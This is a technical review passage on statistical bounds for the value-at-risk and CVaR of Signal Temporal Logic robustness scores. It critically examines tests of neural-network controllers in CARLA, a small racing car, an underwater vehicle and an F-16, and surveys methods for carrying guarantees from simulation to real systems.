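as long as ε is smaller than 1 − β. The reasoning is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share ε of all runs cost more than M, and none cost more than c. With 1,000 runs, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.95, ε is 0.0046, so the bound lies 9% of the way from M to c. The Thomas and Learned-Miller bound would move 4.8% of the probability to c, which is nearly the whole 5% tail. Akella and colleagues apply the same method to the entropic value-at-risk, a measure that is never lower than the CVaR.

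Later work has mainly generalized the Thomas and Learned-Miller result. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) calls it the state of the art and derives it as a special case of a method that bounds the CVaR of one quantity using that of another. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives a version that uses samples of the second quantity, if the difference between the two distributions has a known limit. A tester could then sample a simulator that is easier to run, but only with a reliable limit on how much its costs differ from those of the real system.

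### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also takes a limit from the sorted costs, but gives a different guarantee. It assumes that the N past runs and the next run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next cost is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it stays at or below the cost at position (N + 1)β, rounded up, with probability at least β. For β = 0.95, 19 runs are enough, and the limit is the highest of the 19 costs.

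The highest cost in the sample is therefore the upper limit for 19 runs by conformal prediction, for 90 by the argument of Akella and colleagues, and for 1,060 by the formula of Lindemann and colleagues. Conformal prediction needs so few runs because its guarantee averages over possible samples as well as over the next run. If costs follow a continuous distribution, the highest cost in a sample of 19 runs has a 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, chance of lying below the VaR, in which case more than 5% of future runs will exceed it. A VaR bound keeps the probability of drawing such a sample below δ. The conformal limit is close to a plain estimate of the VaR, and choosing a higher position in the ranking turns it into a VaR bound. Someone who approves a controller for thousands of runs based on one sample needs the VaR bound.

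Lindemann, Qin, Deshmukh and Pappas applied conformal prediction to STL in 2023 to warn of violations during a run. In one version, the method predicts the rest of the trajectory and computes the prediction's robustness score. It uses earlier runs to calculate a conformal limit on how much such predictions overestimate the true score, then subtracts that limit from the new score. If the result is positive, the run will satisfy the specification with at least the chosen probability. The method can flag individual runs, whereas the STL robustness risk describes the system as a whole.

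## What the tests on neural-network controllers showed

Lindemann and colleagues tested four neural networks that steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks had to follow a marked path through a double left turn while a conventional controller kept the speed at 20 km/h. Two used imitation learning (IL) to copy a steering controller built into CARLA. The other two used control barrier functions (CBFs) learned from the same controller's runs. A CBF defines a set of safe states and restricts the steering to commands that keep the car inside it.

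IL-full and CBF-full received the car's full state, including its distance from the path, its orientation and its speed. IL-partial did not receive the speed, and CBF-partial had to estimate the distance from the path from dashboard camera images. Each network drove 1,000 runs with random noise in the steering. The runs began up to 1 metre to either side of the path and up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) off its direction. All runs were on the training course, so they provide no evidence about unfamiliar roads.

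### Five requirements for one turn

The researchers scored every run against five specifications:

1. The car always stays within 2.25 metres of the path.
2. It does so from 10 seconds onwards.
3. Within the first 5 seconds, it comes within 1.25 metres of the path and stays there for 5 seconds.
4. From 10 seconds onwards, whenever it is 1.25 metres or more away, it returns within 5 seconds and stays for another 5.
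5. Whenever it is 1.25 metres or more away, it points back towards the path within 2 seconds, for at least 1 second.

The networks with partial information did badly. On the first specification, IL-partial passed 0.5% of its runs and CBF-partial 36.4%, which is low enough to reject both without a risk measure. The table compares the other two networks, with upper bounds on the cost at δ = 0.01.

| Specification | Passed: IL-full | Passed: CBF-full | Mean: IL-full | Mean: CBF-full | VaR at β = 0.85: IL-full | VaR at β = 0.85: CBF-full |
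|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole drive | 97.5% | 86.3% | −0.248 | −0.375 | −0.168 | 0.135 |
| 2. After 10 seconds | 97.5% | 100% | −0.254 | −0.810 | −0.168 | −0.944 |
| 3. Settling | 100% | 99.8% | −0.652 | −0.297 | −0.584 | −0.157 |
| 4. Returning | 70.3% | 97.4% | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.088 | −0.015 |
| 5. Orientation | 100% | 100% | −0.517 | −0.553 | −0.580 | −0.470 |

For the whole drive, CBF-full appears better by mean cost and IL-full by VaR, but only the VaR result is conclusive. The mean cost lies between −0.610 and −0.248 for IL-full and between −0.736 and −0.375 for CBF-full, so the ranges overlap. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of costs, so a test based on the actual spread might still separate the means. The VaR lies between −0.258 and −0.168 for IL-full and between −0.125 and 0.135 for CBF-full, so these ranges don't overlap. IL-full also has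 the better pass rate, so the VaR doesn't change the choice of controller, but it does show that at least 85% of IL-full's runs stay 17 centimetres or more inside the limit.

The CVaR bounds for the whole drive are 1.436 for IL-full and 1.818 for CBF-full. Lindemann and colleagues clipped the costs at 1.25, and no average of the clipped costs can exceed that, so these bounds are uninformative. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound would have given at most about 0.39 and 0.73 from the same runs.

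Comparing the results for the first two specifications shows when the controllers failed. CBF-full failed 137 runs over the whole drive but none after 10 seconds, so all its failures came in the first 10 seconds. IL-full failed the same 25 runs under both specifications, so each of those runs went out of bounds after 10 seconds. Lindemann and colleagues conclude that IL-full is less risky just after the start and CBF-full is less risky later.

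The fourth specification gives the best reason to look beyond the mean. IL-full failed 29.7% of its runs and CBF-full only 2.6%. The bounds on the mean are almost equal for the two controllers, but their VaRs differ clearly.

On the fifth specification, both controllers passed all 1,000 runs, so with 99% confidence each passes at least 99.5% of the time. Their VaRs still differ, but the scores are hard to interpret because the formula compares distances in metres with angles in radians. A margin of 0.58 could be in either unit.

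### The figures at β = 0.95

Lindemann and colleagues report VaR bounds at β = 0.95 that their formula does not support with 1,000 runs. If these bounds all come from the few highest costs in each sample, they are valid but very loose.

On the first specification, the data show that IL-full has a lower VaR than CBF-full, which is a stronger conclusion than the reported bounds of 0.462 for IL-full and 1.125 for CBF-full support. IL-full passed 975 runs, and about the 967th lowest cost is already a valid upper bound on its VaR, so its VaR is at most 0. The VaR of CBF-full is at least 0.105, because the reported lower bound remains valid.

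On the orientation specification, the reported figures are −0.13 for IL-full and −0.32 for CBF-full, which reverses the order found at lower levels. Lindemann and colleagues attribute this to a long tail in IL-full's costs. But their bound at β = 0.9 is the 952nd lowest cost, which is also a good estimate of the VaR at 0.95. That cost is −0.54 for IL-full and −0.44 for CBF-full, so IL-full still has the lower estimated risk at 0.95. The reversal comes from a handful of extreme runs. It may be real at a level such as 0.999, but 1,000 runs are too few to establish that.

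### How much risk a change can add

Because a bound from simulated runs holds only for the simulator, Cleaveland and colleagues studied how much the risk can rise when the system changes, and they call this increase the risk verification gap. They compare the tested system X with a changed system X̄ run by run, using the same starting point and the same random outcome ω for both. If the two trajectories in a pair never differ by more than Δ, at any moment and for any outcome, then

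R(−ρ(X̄)) ≤ R(−ρ(X)) + Δ

The argument has three steps:

1. A predicate's score is a distance to a boundary, so moving the state by Δ changes the score by at most Δ.
2. Taking the smallest or largest of several scores can't enlarge the change, so the score of the whole run falls by at most Δ.
3. Every cost therefore rises by at most Δ, and so does the risk, provided that R is monotone and that adding a constant to every cost adds the same constant to R. The mean, the VaR and the CVaR all meet these conditions.

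For instance, if the tested VaR is −0.4 and Δ is 0.3, the changed system's VaR is at most −0.1. The risk can also fall by up to Δ, so two controllers are certain to keep the same ranking after the change only if their risks differ by at least 2Δ.

The hard part is finding Δ. One way is to use Lipschitz constants, which bound how much the dynamics, the sensor and the network can each magnify a difference in their inputs. At every time step, the existing difference can grow by some factor, and a new disturbance adds to it. With a factor of 1.1 and a new disturbance of 1 millimetre per step, the bound on the difference after 100 steps is 138 metres. The bound is much tighter for a system with incremental input-to-state stability, where the distance between two runs depends on how much their disturbances differ but doesn't grow with time. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stringent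 assumption and describe training such controllers as an active area of research.

They also give a version in which the largest difference within a pair is a random number Γ:

R(−ρ(X̄)) ≤ R(−ρ(X)) + R(Γ)

This requires a subadditive risk measure, one for which the risk of a sum is never greater than the sum of the risks. The CVaR is subadditive, but the VaR in general is not. Suppose two random variables each equal 1 in 8% of runs and 0 otherwise, and are never both 1 in the same run. Each has a VaR of 0 at β = 0.9, but their sum is 1 in 16% of runs, so its VaR is 1. Cleaveland and colleagues note in an appendix that the VaR isn't subadditive, yet they apply the result to it in both case studies. They could instead have bounded the sum's VaR at β = 0.9 by adding the two VaRs at β = 0.95. Each part exceeds its VaR in at most 5% of runs, so the sum exceeds the bound in at most 10%.

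An engineer needs paired runs of the changed system to estimate R(Γ), and could use the same runs to estimate that system's risk directly. Cleaveland and colleagues concede this, and add that it may be impossible to reproduce the same random outcomes in a simulator and on a real vehicle.

### A small racing car

Cleaveland and colleagues first studied a simulated F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that has to take a right-angled turn in a hallway without coming too close to the walls. The car senses the walls with lidar, which measures distances along 21 laser rays. They used reinforcement learning to train six neural-network controllers on an idealized lidar with a little noise.

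Real laser rays can bounce off shiny surfaces and give readings that are far too long, so the researchers built two altered sensor models. In one, five randomly chosen rays drop out for the whole run. The other is a generative network trained on lidar readings from a real car. They simulated 50,000 runs for each controller and sensor model. The table gives the bounds on the VaR at β = 0.9, with δ = 0.05. The last column gives the bound for the learned sensor that they predicted from the dropped-ray results and the paired differences.

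| Controller | Training sensor | Dropped rays | Sensor learned from real data | Predicted bound for the learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 | 2.02 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 1.83 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 | 1.57 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 1.59 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.81 |

All six controllers have a negative VaR on the training sensor and a positive one on both altered sensors, so a safety case based only on the training sensor would have supported approving all six. With 50,000 runs, the bound is roughly the 92nd percentile of the costs, so a positive value means that at least 8% of the sampled runs violated the specification.

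The controllers rank differently on the two sensors. Controller 1 has the lowest VaR on the training sensor, just ahead of controller 4, and the highest on the sensor learned from real data. Controller 6 comes fifth on the training sensor and first on the learned one. This is compatible with the theorem. The VaRs on the training sensor differ by at most 0.054, so the theorem would guarantee the order only if Δ were 0.027 or less. But the result counts against a remark by Cleaveland and colleagues that the controller with the lowest risk on the tested system will probably also do best on the real one.

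The dropped-ray sensor, though crude, was a better guide to performance on the learned sensor. Controllers 4, 5 and 6 have the lowest VaRs with dropped rays, and controllers 5 and 6 are also the best on the learned sensor. Controller 4 has the lowest VaR of the three with dropped rays, but its CVaR of 0.106 is higher than those of controllers 5 and 6 (0.095 and 0.078). Cleaveland and colleagues argue that this heavy tail was a sign that controller 4 would transfer badly. Their reading is plausible but rests on a single controller.

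The predicted bounds are 12 to 21 times as high as the measured values. For the CVaR, where the theorem does apply, the predictions range from 1.63 to 2.53 and the measured values from 0.10 to 0.18. The predictions are probably so high because Γ counts every difference between two trajectories. If one car is two metres further down the hallway than the other, Γ is at least 2, even if both are equally far from the walls. The predictions correctly identified controllers 5 and 6 as the best two, but they relied on 5,000 paired runs that included the learned sensor.

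The learned sensor is an approximation. To check it, Cleaveland and colleagues fed real lidar readings to the six networks and compared the resulting steering commands with those from each simulated sensor. The learned sensor came closest for every network, but for controller 5 the commands still looked quite different. Cleaveland and colleagues didn't measure the risk of a physical car.

### An underwater vehicle

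The second case study is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seafloor and inspects it with sonar. Whenever it gets too close to the pipeline or too far away, it has to return to the permitted range within a set time. Cleaveland and colleagues trained four controllers on a simplified, partly linear model and treated a detailed physics simulator as the real system. They identify the controllers by the safety range used in training. The table gives the controllers' risk figures at β = 0.9, from 5,000 runs of the simplified model and 300 of the physics simulator.

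| Safety range | VaR, simplified model | VaR, physics simulator | CVaR, simplified model | CVaR, physics simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.12 | −7.94 | −7.03 | −4.37 |
| 15 | −1.89 | 5.08 | 2.31 | 13.12 |
| 30 | −8.29 | −6.03 | −5.27 | 8.78 |
| 50 | −10.07 | −8.40 | −7.37 | −5.49 |

In these tests, the simplified model predicted the controllers' ranking in the physics simulator well. The ranking by CVaR is the same on both systems, and the ranking by VaR differs only for controllers 10 and 50, which were almost tied. The VaR can still miss severe violations. In the physics simulator, controller 30 has a comfortably negative VaR, but its CVaR is 8.78, so its worst runs include severe violations.

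The figures for the physics simulator are better read as estimates than as guaranteed bounds. With 300 runs and δ = 0.05, Cleaveland and colleagues' VaR formula has a margin of 0.16, so it yields no finite bound at β = 0.9. A finite bound would need about 890 runs. Their CVaR method would move 7% of the probability, most of the worst tenth, to the highest possible cost. Since a violation has a positive cost, values as low as −4.37 and −5.49 are hard to reconcile with that method.

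The predicted VaR bounds for the physics simulator range from 5.2 to 28.1. Because all are positive, they would have certified none of the controllers, although three of the four measured VaRs are negative. Both systems are simulators. Cleaveland and colleagues describe the results as further evidence that lower risk in simulation means lower risk in the real world, but leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

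### Guarantees for a changed system since 2025

More recent methods bound the change in the distribution of runs, so they don't need to match random outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the conformal warnings that Lindemann and others developed for STL. One of its measures of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the tested and deployed systems. If this distance is at most ε, the deployed system's VaR at level β is at most the tested system's VaR at level β + ε.

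Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an F-16 that must stay at or above 60 feet. They added random noise to one simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the tested system and 3.5 feet for the deployed one. They wanted their lower limit on the robustness score to hold in 80% of flights. With ε = 0.142, the adjusted method met this target but the ordinary one did not. The engineer has to assume ε or estimate it from deployment data. An ε of 0.142 also rules out any VaR bound above β = 0.858.

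Total variation measures how often runs differ, and Δ measures how far apart they can get. A rare but drastic malfunction gives a small ε and a huge Δ. A constant offset of one centimetre between a very precise simulator and a real car could give an ε close to 1 but a Δ of only one centimetre.

The Wasserstein distance is a compromise between the two: the average distance between the runs of two systems when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. If the average is w, at most a fraction w/r of the pairs can be more than r apart. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) has a similar ratio in its guarantee for sets that should contain a system's future states.

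The same reasoning makes STL margins useful when conditions change, because they give a lower bound on the new pass rate, which the old pass rate alone can't. In CARLA, at least 90% of CBF-full's runs keep a margin of 0.924 metres after the first 10 seconds. If real conditions changed the controller's distance from the path by a w of 5 centimetres, at most 5.4% of runs would shift by more than that margin, so at least 84.6% would still pass.

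A shift of Wasserstein distance w raises the CVaR risk by at most w/(1 − β), because a robustness score never changes by more than the trajectory does. *DR2-MPPI* (2026) uses a similar correction to steer robots around moving obstacles whose predicted paths may be wrong. The researchers tested it in simulation and on hardware, but they chose the size of the allowed shift by experiment and state that the results aren't a safety guarantee.

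Another approach is to reweight the old data. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) learn STL formulas from recorded trajectories. They use a small set of deployment data to estimate how much more or less likely each trajectory has become, and weight the calibration data accordingly. This avoids a worst-case ε, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated weights are.

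In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) build the statistical check into training, which Cleaveland and colleagues had proposed as future work. The training procedure gradually enlarges the region in which the controller operates safely and returns the controller together with the region that passed the check.

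Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, obtain guarantees for physical robots by running some trials both in simulation and on hardware. They average the simulated scores and correct the result by the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. For a robot arm that picks up objects, 60 paired evaluations and 700 further simulations gave a confidence interval of width 0.16, compared with 0.187 from the real evaluations alone. This reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over a quarter. The simulations did not help in a task where real and simulated scores were uncorrelated.

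Badithela and colleagues bound the mean score rather than the tail. Their method could in principle also bound a VaR, because the probability that a cost stays below a threshold is the mean of a score that is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. But only about three of 60 real trials would fall in the worst 5%.
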